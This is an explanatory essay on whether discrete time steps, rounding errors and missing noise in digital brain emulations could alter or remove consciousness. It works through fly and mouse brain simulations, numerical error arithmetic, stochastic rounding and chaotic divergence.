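# Time steps, rounding errors and missing noise as threats to consciousness in simulated brains

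## What changes when a brain is run on a digital computer?

A brain emulation is a simulation that reproduces a particular brain's mechanisms closely enough for them to generate that brain's behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but neuroscientists already run neuron-by-neuron models of entire insect brains. The prospect of doing the same for a person raises the question of whether the running program would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that program.

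An emulation could fail because the scan missed something, such as a class of connections or a hormone. Numerical fidelity is a separate problem, which would remain even if the scan captured all the wiring and every relevant property of the cells. A digital computer advances its model in discrete time steps, rounds the numbers it stores, computes its "random" numbers from a fixed formula and approximates continuous physical processes. Could any of that remove or alter consciousness? And if the program drifts from what the original brain would have done, by amounts too small for anyone to notice, does the drift matter morally?

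In *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for the technology, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) use "simulation" for a model with only some of the original's relevant properties and "emulation" for a model with all of them. They use "mind emulation" for one that is also accurate enough to produce a mind's inner experience. They call the choice of relevant properties crucial and illustrate it with ordinary software emulators. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and how the processor changes them, but not the currents in its transistors. This works because engineers designed the old computer so that the fine detail of the currents would not matter. No one designed the brain this way, and the dispute over time steps and rounding is largely about which level of physical detail, if any, a simulated brain can leave out.

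### One neuron, one step at a time

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down, and without input it leaks back to a resting value. If it climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, a spike, which travels on to other neurons. The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces all this to two equations and a rule for spikes. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for every neuron in their model of the fruit fly's brain:

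dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / τ_m

dg/dt = −g / τ_g

Here v is the voltage and g is the summed input from other neurons, both in millivolts, and dv/dt is the rate at which v is changing. The voltage moves towards V_rest + g with a time constant τ_m of 20 ms, faster the further away it is, while g fades to zero with a time constant τ_g of 5 ms. The resting voltage, V_rest, is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV. When v crosses the threshold, the model registers a spike, resets v to V_rest and holds it there for 2.2 ms. After a delay of 1.8 ms, the spike shifts g in each receiving neuron by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two cells, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory.

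These equations fix a value of v for every instant, and there are infinitely many instants in a millisecond. A computer calculates v only at regular intervals. The interval, Δt, is the time step. The simplest method, forward Euler, takes the rate of change at the start of the step and treats it as constant until the end:

v(t + Δt) = v(t) + Δt × (g(t) − (v(t) − V_rest)) / τ_m

If the voltage v is 2 mV above rest, g is 10 mV and the time step is 0.1 ms, the voltage rises at (10 − 2)/20 = 0.4 mV per millisecond and reaches 2.04 mV above rest after one step. Over the same step, g falls from 10 to 9.8 mV. The next step starts from these values and brings the voltage to 2.0788 mV above rest. After each update, the program checks whether v has passed the threshold. One second of simulated time takes 10,000 of these updates for every neuron.

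### Four departures from the living brain

The most visible departure in that calculation is discrete time. The true rate of change falls slightly during the 0.1 ms step, and Euler's method ignores this. A better method can remove nearly all of that error. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran a model of the fly's brain and nerve cord on one reconfigurable chip, using decay factors from the exact solution of the equations. But as long as a program checks for spikes only once per step, spikes can happen only at the end of a step. A threshold crossing at 3.42 ms becomes a spike at 3.5 ms, and two spikes that were 0.03 ms apart in the animal may become simultaneous. On Ye's chip, the order in which simultaneous spikes reach a neuron affects the result, because the arithmetic rounds and clips after each one. The chip therefore delivers them in the order of the sending neurons' identification numbers,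 which corresponds to nothing in the fly. Delays must also be whole numbers of steps. With steps of 0.1 ms, the model's 1.8 ms delay and 2.2 ms rest period are exactly 18 and 22 steps. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, moved the fly brain model onto Intel's brain-inspired Loihi 2 chips. They also tried 1 ms steps for speed, which made both the delay and the rest period 2 steps long.

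A computer with finite precision stores each number with a limited number of digits. The gap between a value and the nearest number the machine can store is the rounding error. Ye stores voltage in units of 1/128 mV, so the threshold, 7 mV above rest, is the whole number 896. Each change in voltage also has to be a whole number of units. Simple arithmetic on Ye's update rule shows that a neuron without input, within about 0.78 mV of rest, should move back toward rest by less than half a unit per step. That change rounds to zero, so the voltage stays where it is instead of leaking back to rest. SpiNNaker, a computer designed for brain simulation, has finer units, generally 1/32,768 mV for voltages, according to SpiNNaker's *sPyNNaker Limitations and Extensions*. Limited digits also restrict the range of values. Wang and colleagues used nine bits for each connection strength, which allows values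 from −256 to 255. The strengths in the original model ran from −2405 to 1897, so the team reduced the outliers to fit.

Living neurons are also noisy. Ion channels, the pores that carry current through the membrane, open and shut at random, and a synapse may or may not release its transmitter when a spike arrives. Digital arithmetic has no such randomness, so programmers who want noise use pseudorandom numbers, which pass tests for randomness but are computed by a fixed rule from a starting value called the seed. Each core of a Loihi 2 chip generates them with a linear-feedback shift register, a row of bits that moves along one place at a time, with each new bit calculated from some of the old ones. Wang and colleagues used it to imitate the taste of sugar by driving about 20 sensory neurons with irregular spikes at an average of 150 per second, or a 1.5% chance in each 0.1 ms step. Restarting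 the generator from the same seed produces the same spikes.

"Simplified dynamics" can mean that a model leaves features out or that it approximates the features it includes. Shiu and colleagues say their model neurons lack shape, receptor dynamics, direct electrical junctions, neuropeptides and neuromodulation. The assumed complete scan would fill these gaps, but approximations would remain. The integrate-and-fire model reduces a spike, which in a living cell is a wave of current with a shape and a duration, to an event at a single moment. Detailed models divide a neuron's branches into compartments and give each a single voltage, though the voltage in a real branch varies smoothly along its length. They usually also describe thousands of separate channels by the average fraction that are open. A programmer with perfect data would still have to decide how many compartments to use and which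 averages to take.

### Two ways a departure could matter

If rounding silences neurons, or a coarse time step breaks up a rhythm, the emulation no longer does what the brain did, and any mental life that depended on the original activity may change or stop. These errors vary in size, and engineers can reduce them at each step by shortening the step, using more bits of precision or choosing a better numerical method. However, chaos, the exponential growth of tiny differences, may limit how much this helps over longer periods.

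A simulation could reproduce every spike correctly and still lack something that consciousness needs. Someone might hold that experience requires time without gaps, continuously varying quantities or physical randomness, and that a digital computer has none of these in the respects that matter for experience. Shortening the time step would not answer this objection, because a model with a step of a billionth of a second is as discrete as one with a step of a millisecond. Comparing behaviour would not reveal the loss either, since the objection assumes that the behaviour is the same.

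Which of these worries a person takes seriously depends mostly on their theory of consciousness. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, regardless of what physical system does it. A functionalist can accept the loss of continuity or physical noise as long as the computation is preserved, but has to care about errors that change it. Biological naturalism, a name that comes from the philosopher John Searle, is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. Someone who holds this view has reason to doubt that even an emulation free of numerical error would be conscious, and better arithmetic would not remove that doubt. One intermediate position is that consciousness does not need life but does need continuous dynamics, which an analogue electronic device might have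 and a digital one would lack.

Functionalism alone does not settle how much error an emulation can tolerate. That depends on the grain of "the right computation", meaning the level of detail at which two states of a system count as the same or different. If the sixth decimal place of every voltage is part of the computation, any rounding at that place changes it, but if only the number of spikes in each hundredth of a second matters, most rounding changes nothing. *Fundamentals of Whole Brain Emulation*, a paper on how to represent brain states for emulation, proposes that an emulation needs enough precision to predict how the brain's active states would naturally develop, as far as random processes allow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a similar standard, a "softer" form of emulation whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Both are standards of functional accuracy, and a critic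 who thinks that consciousness needs continuity can accept them as such without being persuaded that an emulation that meets them would be conscious. The stricter definition that Sandberg and Bostrom sketch describes even the original system as a series of steps, each state following from the last by a rule, and so assumes that nothing essential happens between steps.

### What the largest current simulations use

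No simulation today is a full brain emulation. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a viable emulation needs at least the wiring, some of the non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity and connections that change with use, and finds no model with all of these. In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. The models below have fewer neurons but draw on much more biological detail.

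| Simulation | Neurons | Neuron model | Time step | Precision | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Shiu and colleagues | 127,400 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | Floating point | Random input to chosen neurons |
| Fly brain on Loihi 2, Wang and colleagues | about 140,000 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 0.1 or 1 ms | Fixed point, 9-bit connection strengths | Pseudorandom input to sugar-sensing neurons |
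| Fly brain and nerve cord, Ye | 166,700 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 0.1 ms | Fixed point, 24 bits for a neuron's whole state | None described |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | about 9 million | Many compartments, with ion channels | 0.1 ms by default | Not given in the simulator's documentation | None in the released version, which takes constant current |

The fly models are related. Wang and colleagues reimplemented the network of Shiu and colleagues, and Ye used the same type of neuron with a newer wiring map that includes the nerve cord. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes the Shiu model as a genuine whole-brain spiking model, though with highly simplified neurons. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected that model to a virtual fly body, which adds a second, much coarser time step. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual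 Embodied Fly* (2026), brain and body exchange signals only every 15 ms, which it concedes may be too slow for some behaviours.

The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced the mouse cortex model together with the Allen Institute, a US research institute. The model has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and it ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Its neurons have branching shapes reconstructed from real cells. *File Formats*, part of the documentation for the Neulite simulator behind the project, lists 15 types of ion channel for these neurons. But the main channels sit around the cell body, and a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one, according to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*. Neulite's *Configuration* gives the 0.1 ms time step as a default that users can change. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that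 the achievement shows such simulations are technically feasible, but that biological realism would take far more experimental data and modelling work.

These models differ from brain tissue most in their treatment of noise. In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, a neuron without input never fires, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Ye feeds constant drive to neurons in an early visual area. The mouse software picks synapse positions on the cell at random before the run begins, and the released version has no random input after that. Because present emulations largely leave noise out, whether pseudorandom numbers can replace a brain's noise is mostly a question about future ones.

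Ye's tests also show that the effect of losing precision depends on how the precision is reduced. The reference version used 41 bits for each neuron's state, too many for the chip. Ye's 24-bit code keeps full precision over the normal range of values and rounds only the extreme ones. Over 20 simulated seconds it reproduced only 42% of the spikes exactly, but its population activity correlated with the reference at 0.99 or better, and the network gave the same answers as the reference when classifying 10,000 handwritten digits. A cruder 24-bit format, with fewer digits for every value, suppressed 62.6% of the spikes, and its population correlation fell to between zero and 0.41. It still classified 87.8% of the digits correctly, against 86.9% for the reference. Ye had tuned the cruder format for accuracy on a small set of training images, so the small improvement means little, but the result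 shows that a network can lose most of its internal activity without becoming less accurate at its task.

The milder case, in which most individual spikes differ but the population behaves almost exactly as before, poses the harder problem for a theory of consciousness. A functionalist who counts single spikes as part of the computation must conclude that the computation changed, while one who counts only population activity can say that it hardly did.

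## How large are the errors from time steps and rounding?

For a single neuron, the errors are easy to work out with a pocket calculator. Take a neuron with the fly model's time constant of 20 ms, and suppose that some input has pushed its voltage away from rest and then stopped. As the voltage leaks back, the exact solution leaves a fraction e^(−t/20) of the deviation after t milliseconds, which is 0.3679 after 20 ms. Euler's method with 0.1 ms steps takes away 1/200 of the remaining deviation at each step, so after 200 steps it leaves

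0.995^200 = 0.3670

With 0.1 ms steps, a deviation that began at 10 mV has shrunk to 3.670 mV instead of 3.679 mV. The simulated voltage decays slightly too fast because the method applies the leak rate from the start of each step, when the leak is fastest, to the whole step. Steps of 1 ms would leave 3.585 mV, an error about ten times as large, and steps of 0.01 ms would cut the error to a tenth. A method whose error shrinks in proportion to the step is called first-order. Runge-Kutta methods that sample the rate of change more than once per step are more accurate. A second-order one with 0.1 ms steps would have an error of less than two millionths of the starting deviation.

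Euler's method fails if the time step is too long for the process being simulated. Each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − Δt/τ, where Δt is the step length and τ is the process's time constant. If a process had a time constant of 0.04 ms, steps of 0.1 ms would make this factor −1.5, so the deviation would change sign and grow by half at every step. A programmer would notice that at once, but other failures are harder to spot. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) cites a 1991 finding that large steps can make some numerical methods show a chaotic system as stable.

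### Spikes on a grid

An error in the voltage fades as the voltage leaks away, but an error in the time of a spike spreads to other neurons. If spikes can occur only at whole time steps, each one comes up to one step late. Suppose a neuron with steady input should fire every 12.53 ms. With 0.1 ms steps it fires every 12.6 ms, so after 80 spikes, or about a second, it is 5.6 ms behind. A neighbour that should fire every 12.58 ms also fires every 12.6 ms. In the animal, the two cells would drift apart by 0.05 ms with every spike, but if they start together in the simulation, they keep firing together for as long as the input lasts.

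Shelley and Tao (2001) showed in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks* that resetting the voltage at the end of the step makes any method first-order, however accurate its formula for the voltage. They simulated a ring of 128 neurons for one second, during which each neuron spiked about 11 times. Standard second- and fourth-order Runge-Kutta methods were no more accurate than Euler's method with a correction for spike times. The error can be reduced by fitting a curve through the voltages at both ends of the step, finding when the curve crossed the threshold, and recalculating the voltage after the reset from that moment. With this correction, the fourth-order method reached six-digit accuracy with steps of 0.5 ms. A corrected second-order method needed steps of 0.01 ms, and a first-order method would have needed steps of a millionth of a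 millisecond.

Networks do not always average out these errors in individual voltages. In *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) found that standard methods reproduce the synchronization of large networks correctly only with very small time steps. In *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) repeated the test with 128 neurons, each exciting all the others. They measured synchrony by dividing the fluctuation in the population's average voltage by the fluctuation in a single neuron's voltage. This ratio is 1 if all the neurons move together and close to 0 if they are independent.

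With spikes tied to the grid, this measure was considerably off even with steps of about 0.03 ms. When the program calculated spike times within the step, the measure was accurate with steps eight times as long. Morrison and colleagues found that keeping the error in synchrony to about 1% required spike times accurate to 0.01 ms or better. The 0.1 ms grid of the current fly models allows timing errors ten times as large. But the distortion vanished as the network approached a state in which the neurons fired independently, so the danger is greatest for circuits with strong shared rhythms. People who build simulators know the problem well. NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, part of the documentation for a neural network simulator, demonstrates it on the same kind of 128-neuron network.

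A coarse time grid can also miss a spike if the voltage rises past the threshold and falls back below it within one step. But Morrison and colleagues thought it pointless to use tiny steps to get exact spike times in networks that are already chaotic, because even adding the same numbers in a different order soon changes which neurons fire when. They considered all step sizes equally good if they preserve the large-scale measures of interest, and suggested as a rule of thumb that spike times should be about ten times as precise as the timescale of the phenomenon under study.

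### How finely a computer stores a voltage

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, as a fixed-length binary number multiplied by a power of two. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with their size. Between 64 and 128, double precision has 2^52 evenly spaced values, single precision has 2^23 and half precision has 2^10. Fixed-point formats have the same gap everywhere. The gaps for voltages near 70 mV are as follows:

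| Format | Gap between stored voltages | Distance from rest at which the leak can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 0.000000000000014 mV | 0.0000000000014 mV |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 0.0000076 mV | 0.00076 mV |
| Fixed point, 15 binary places (32 bits) | 0.000031 mV | 0.0031 mV |
| Fixed point, 7 binary places (16 bits) | 0.0078 mV | 0.78 mV |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 0.0625 mV | about 6 mV |

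The last column follows from Euler's method. With 0.1 ms steps and a 20 ms time constant, each update moves the voltage 1/200 of the way to rest. As on Ye's chip, rounding cancels any movement of less than half a gap, so here the voltage stops moving toward rest once it is within 100 gaps of it. The error is too small to notice in double or single precision, but in half precision it keeps the neuron from working properly.

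Suppose the resting voltage is −70 mV and the neuron starts at −55 mV. The voltage falls in uneven jumps until it reaches −64 mV. The next update should lower it by 0.005 × 6 = 0.03 mV, to −64.03 mV. The nearest values that half precision can store are −64 and −64.0625, and −64.03 is closer to −64, so the program stores −64 again. The same rounding happens at each step, so the voltage stays at −64 mV until new input arrives. A voltage that rises towards rest from −80 mV stops at about −76 mV for the same reason.

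So the single resting voltage becomes a band about 12 mV wide, and the neuron's voltage settles at the upper or lower end depending on which side it approached from. If the threshold is −50 mV, the neuron needs a push of 14 mV to fire from the upper end and 26 mV from the lower, where a real neuron would always need 20 mV. The effect of an isolated input on a real neuron of this kind fades within about a tenth of a second, but in the simulated one a trace of it remains indefinitely.

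Shorter time steps make this worse. With steps of 0.01 ms, the first update from −55 mV would be 0.0075 mV. This is less than half the gap between representable values at that voltage, so the voltage would never leave −55 mV. In *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*, Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) warn of the same stagnation when low-precision simulations take short steps. An engineer who shortens the step to reduce the integration error may therefore also need more precision.

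A programmer could avoid this failure by storing the voltage's distance from rest instead of the voltage itself. Half-precision numbers are much closer together near 6 than near 64, so an update of 0.03 mV would no longer be rounded away. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, which is why voltages on Ye's chip can get stuck even though the chip measures them from rest.

A simulation doesn't have to store voltages in 16 bits, but the hardware market is moving toward lower precision. *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026) reports that the change from Nvidia's HGX B200 systems to the B300 cut double-precision throughput by about 97% and raised 4-bit throughput by half. Emulating a human brain would take enormous computing power, so its builders would have a strong reason to use the lowest-precision arithmetic that works.

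### Rounding at random

Stochastic rounding picks randomly between the two nearest storable values, with the closer one proportionally more likely. For the neuron stuck at −64 mV, the exact next value is −64.03 mV, which is 48% of the way to −64.0625 mV. The voltage therefore has a 48% chance of moving to −64.0625 mV and otherwise stays at −64 mV, so the average movement is exactly the 0.03 mV the equation gives. The voltage drifts down irregularly until it reaches −70 mV, where the update is zero. A single stochastic rounding can be wrong by almost the whole gap between storable values, twice the worst case for rounding to nearest, but over many steps the errors tend to cancel.

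The best test of this on neurons comes from the group behind SpiNNaker. In *Accuracy and Efficiency in Fixed-Point Neural ODE Solvers*, Hopkins and Furber (2015) looked for fast and accurate ways to solve the Izhikevich neuron, a compact model that can imitate many firing patterns, in fixed-point arithmetic. The group later found that part of the error in that work came from the compiler, the program that translates source code for the chip. It cut off the extra digits of constants instead of rounding them, so 0.04 became about 0.03998 when the closest available value was about 0.04001. *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues, 2019) reports that using the closest values made the spike times significantly more accurate. Such a small error matters because a wrong constant pushes the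 neuron the same way at every step.

Hopkins and colleagues then gave a regularly spiking neuron a steady current, used 0.1 ms steps and recorded when it fired its 650th spike, after about 69 seconds of simulated time. They compared each kind of arithmetic with the same method in double precision. One of their solvers, a second-order Runge-Kutta method, gave these results:

| Rounding | 32-bit fixed point | 16-bit fixed point |
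|---|---|---|
| Always down | 131 ms early | 21.7 s early |
| To nearest | 2 ms late | No spikes |
| Stochastic, average of 100 runs | 4 ms late | 0.9 s late |

In 32 bits, rounding to nearest happened to do slightly better than stochastic rounding with this solver. But stochastic rounding came closest to double precision in seven of the eight combinations of solver and neuron type, and its average error never exceeded 4.4 ms in any of the eight. Rounding to nearest was off by as much as 68 ms, and even single-precision floating point by up to 30 ms. In 16 bits, rounding to nearest stopped the regularly spiking neuron from firing, because an update inside the calculation was too small to store. Always rounding down made it fire nearly 50% faster than it should. With stochastic rounding the neuron did fire, but consistently late, so the random errors did not cancel completely at this precision.

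### Errors that act like noise and errors that do not

Hopkins and colleagues remark that the timing errors under stochastic rounding look like a random walk, the path of someone who takes each step in a random direction. This suggests that the most useful way to sort numerical errors is by whether their directions are random. If each error is as likely to go up as down, regardless of the neuron's state, the total after n steps typically grows with the square root of n. If every error goes the same way, the total grows in proportion to n. Simulating 100 seconds in steps of 0.1 ms takes a million steps. Over that many steps, errors of one unit each typically add up to about a thousand units if their directions are random, and to a million if they all go the same way.

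Errors in random directions act like a little extra noise, and whether they matter depends on how large they are compared with the noise the brain already has. Systematic errors can change what the neuron does, however small each one is. The late spikes on a time grid, the truncated constants and the stuck voltage are all systematic errors.

Rounding to the nearest stored number can produce either noise-like or systematic errors. When a typical update spans many gaps between stored numbers, the digits that rounding removes are close to random, so the error behaves much like noise. When the update is smaller than half a gap, rounding removes all of it every time. An engineer can therefore get a good idea of which kind of error to expect before running any simulation, by comparing the smallest updates that matter in the model with the gaps in the number format.

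Adding noise can also reduce rounding errors. Audio engineers have long added faint noise, known as dither, to digital signals so that sounds smaller than the last digit still affect the recording. Hopkins and colleagues did the same with simulated neurons, adding random fluctuations to the input current. Even the smallest amount they tested made single-precision results more accurate in every case. With fluctuations of less than a tenth of a percent of the current, most of the number formats gave nearly the same spike times. The benefits were less consistent than those of stochastic rounding. Still, they suggest that a model with realistic synaptic noise may tolerate coarser arithmetic than one without it, and most neurons in today's fly models have no such noise.

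One can test whether rounding errors matter in a whole simulation by adding noise of known size and checking whether low precision distorts the results more than the noise does. Karp and Jansson (2025) do this for turbulent flow in *Robustness and uncertainty of direct numerical simulation under the influence of rounding*, comparing averages over the flow. One could test a brain model the same way by comparing firing rates and synchrony.

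### When exact arithmetic gives the wrong answer

Nobody expects a simulation of a chaotic system to follow the exact trajectory for long. Researchers rely instead on averages over long runs or many runs, and hope that rounding leaves these unchanged. The doubling map is the simplest case in which it does not. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

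In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and "mod 1" deletes the digit that has crossed the point. Starting from 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal, the map gives 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1, and reaches 0 on the fourth step. A double-precision number between one half and 1 has 53 binary places, so it reaches zero within 53 steps and stays there. Almost every real number has binary digits that go on forever without repeating, so its true trajectory never settles, and it spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the interval. The computer therefore gives a long-run average of 0 instead of the true value of 0.5.

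The computer rounds only once in this calculation, when it stores the starting number, and every step after that is exact. More precision only postpones the collapse. *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) gives 23 steps to collapse in single precision. Ah-Weng and Coveney give up to 149, because they include the smallest numbers the format can hold. Stochastic rounding doesn't prevent the collapse, because the exact steps leave nothing to round. Klöwer and colleagues prevented it with an unusual number format that stores logarithms. Subtraction is inexact in that format, and the rounding errors keep supplying new digits.

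The example also weakens a common defence of chaotic simulations. Under certain conditions, the shadowing lemma guarantees that a computed trajectory stays close to some true trajectory of the system, though not the one that starts from the same point. Boghosian and colleagues point out that the lemma doesn't guarantee that this true trajectory is typical. In the doubling map, the computed sequence is itself a true trajectory, but it starts from a number with finitely many digits and is about as untypical as possible. In 2001, Shelley and Tao described shadowing in networks of neurons as an open question.

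To check whether the doubling map's failure was peculiar to doubling in binary arithmetic, Boghosian and colleagues replaced the 2 with other multipliers and worked out the long-run single-precision results for all of the roughly one billion possible starting values. With multipliers such as 4/3 and 3/2, the system settled into one of a small number of repeating cycles instead of collapsing to zero. For 3/2 there were ten cycles, the longest of which repeated after 11,050 steps. The averages they calculated were wrong by up to 7.5% for 3/2 and 14% for 4/3, and a user would have seen no sign of the error in the output.

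They concluded that more precision would not solve the problem. Klöwer and colleagues, again including Coveney, later found this too pessimistic. For multipliers from 1 to just below 2, the results improved from half to single to double precision. More precision failed to help only for even whole numbers, such as 2. Ah-Weng and Coveney add that the improvement need not be steady. For one standard chaotic map, the long-run error was about six times larger with 24 binary digits than with 23.

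Ah-Weng and Coveney also show that the damage happens when trajectories merge. Two trajectories that round to the same stored number are identical from then on, while the true ones would have separated again. Each merger leaves fewer states in use. In the same map, fewer than a million of about a billion single-precision states were still reachable after 100 steps. Stochastic rounding can help by moving trajectories out of false cycles, but a random step can also land a trajectory on a value such as zero, where it then stays. In one case, the error with stochastic rounding was 165 times smaller than with rounding to nearest when both used 24 digits, but 2.4 times larger when both used 11.

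They advise running many short simulations instead of one long one, since the averages often improve for a while and then deteriorate. This works for a physicist who wants an average, but not for someone who wants to emulate a person, because a person's mental life would be one very long run.

### From one variable to a brain

A brain model has vastly more variables than these maps, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the errors better or worse. Boghosian and colleagues argued that if such a simple system goes wrong, a more complex one will probably go wrong in subtler ways. *Sharkovskii's theorem and the limits of digital computers* (Coveney, 2024) argues more generally that no finite set of numbers can reproduce all the properties of a chaotic system. A computer without an outside source of randomness must also eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats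 itself.

Klöwer and colleagues tested how the number of variables affects the length of cycles in the Lorenz 1996 system, a toy model of the atmosphere whose size can be adjusted. In half precision, the longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps with four variables, 294,995 with five and about 33 billion with nine. If the trend continued, a model with a million variables would take roughly 10^100,000 steps to repeat, far more than any computer could run. The model's long-run statistics were virtually the same in half precision as in double.

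This is better evidence than an analogy with one-variable maps, and it suggests that false cycles are unlikely in a large brain model. But the variables of the Lorenz system are all alike and all keep changing, and Klöwer and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other systems. Many neurons in a brain model spend much of their time near rest, where the updates are smallest and rounding is most likely to erase them. Having many variables does not prevent this, because each voltage gets stuck independently of the others.

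Rounding most affects the quantities that change most slowly. In many models of learning, a synapse grows stronger or weaker by a tiny amount each time its two neurons fire together. Suppose a program stores a strength of 1 in half precision, where the next value up is about 1.001. If each event should add 0.0001, rounding to nearest discards the change every time, and after ten thousand events the synapse is exactly as strong as before. Hopkins and colleagues cite an early study of artificial neural networks in which training began to fail below 12 bits for this reason. With stochastic rounding, the network performed well with as few as 4 bits. Intel's first Loihi chip used stochastic rounding for the 7-bit records of recent spikes that its learning rule depends on. Without such a remedy, an emulation's neurons could fire normally from one second to the next, yet the emulation could still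 be unable to learn anything that takes many small changes.

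## How fast do small errors grow in a simulated brain?

A small error in one neuron's voltage decays, but it may first make the neuron spike slightly early. The early spike nudges hundreds or thousands of other neurons, and a few of them fire when they otherwise wouldn't have. In a chaotic network these differences keep growing, so even errors that behave like harmless noise will eventually change the simulation's course.

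### The Lyapunov exponent

Take two copies of a network whose states differ by a tiny amount d₀. After a time t, the difference is on average

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If it is positive, the difference between the copies grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every interval of length 1/λ, and if it is negative, the difference shrinks. A network has as many exponents as it has variables, one for each independent direction in which a nudge could move its state. A random nudge nearly always points at least partly in the direction in which differences grow fastest, so the largest exponent soon sets the overall growth rate.

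The difference between the copies stops growing when it is as large as the difference between two states of the same network at unrelated times. Both copies still move among the states that the network normally visits, called its attractor, but they are no longer in the same state at the same time.

Suppose differences grow by a factor of e every 10 ms. In double precision, a rounding error is about 10^-16 of the number it affects. To become as large as the number itself, the error has to grow by a factor of 10^16. The natural logarithm of 10^16 is 36.8, so this takes 368 ms. One more bit of precision halves the starting error and delays the divergence by 10 ms × ln 2, or 6.9 ms.

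| Format | Largest relative rounding error | Time to reach full size |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 2^-11 | 76 ms |
| Single precision | 2^-24 | 166 ms |
| Double precision | 2^-53 | 367 ms |
| Quadruple precision | 2^-113 | 783 ms |

At this rate, following the exact trajectory for a day would take about 12.5 million bits per stored number. Most simulations also have larger errors than rounding. The error of Euler's method in the earlier example, about a thousandth of the starting deviation, reaches full size in only about 70 ms.

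The 10 ms is a round number chosen for illustration. The studies below imply values from 0.1 ms to a few tens of milliseconds, but they do not all measure the same thing. In one type of network, the exponents are negative.

### One extra spike

Neuroscientists have tested the brain's sensitivity by adding a single spike and looking for its effects. London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the whisker area of the cortex in living rats for *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010). They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to, and they detected a small rise in the firing of the surrounding network. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates, because exact spike patterns would be too easily disturbed. More recently, Dietmar Plenz of the US National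 Institute of Mental Health has described widespread responses to single artificial spikes in awake mice, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *How single neurons broadcast novelty through brain* (2025).

If each of those 28 spikes set off 28 more, the whole cortex would be firing within a few rounds. That does not happen, so inhibition must cancel most of the excess. But this does not restore the original pattern, because the neurons that fall silent may not be the ones that fired because of the extra spike. Experimenters cannot return a rat's brain to an earlier state to find out what it would have done without that spike.

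In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) simulated a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses in the cortex and thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They based the long-range wiring on a scan of a human brain, the local circuits on data from cats and the firing patterns on data from rats. Random releases of transmitter kept the network active for the first 30 minutes of simulated time while its synapses adjusted. When they then switched this noise off, the network stayed active by itself.

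They ran the model twice from the same saved state, adding one spike to a neuron in the frontal cortex in one of the runs. That spike caused other spikes to appear or disappear, and eventually the activity of every neuron changed. On average, the total electrical activity took 400 ms to diverge by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and neither the type nor the location of the neuron made a significant difference. As a crude estimate, a disturbance that spreads from one neuron to a million in 400 ms grows by a factor of e about every 29 ms.

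A smaller disturbance, the input from a single synapse, took longer to spread and often had no effect. Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure whether their result meant that single spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns count, or that every spike helps determine what the brain does next.

### Restarting a piece of cortex

The most informative experiment of this kind, reported in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019), used a much more detailed model of a much smaller piece of brain. The model is the Blue Brain Project's simulation of a patch of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. It includes noise adjusted to match laboratory measurements. Each synapse can fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, or release some without a spike. In 1,137 neurons that fire irregularly, some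 potassium channels open and close at random. Every neuron also receives a current with a very faint random component.

Nolte and colleagues ran the model, saved the value of every variable, and restarted it twice from the saved state with different random numbers. They did this for 40 saved states. Within 20 ms, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. Fitting an exponential curve to the first 40 ms gave a time constant of 22.7 ms for the distance between voltages and 11.5 ms for their correlation. These time constants describe how quickly the runs lost their resemblance under continual new noise, so they are not Lyapunov exponents, which describe how quickly one tiny difference grows. Traces of the common starting point remained detectable for 200 to 400 ms.

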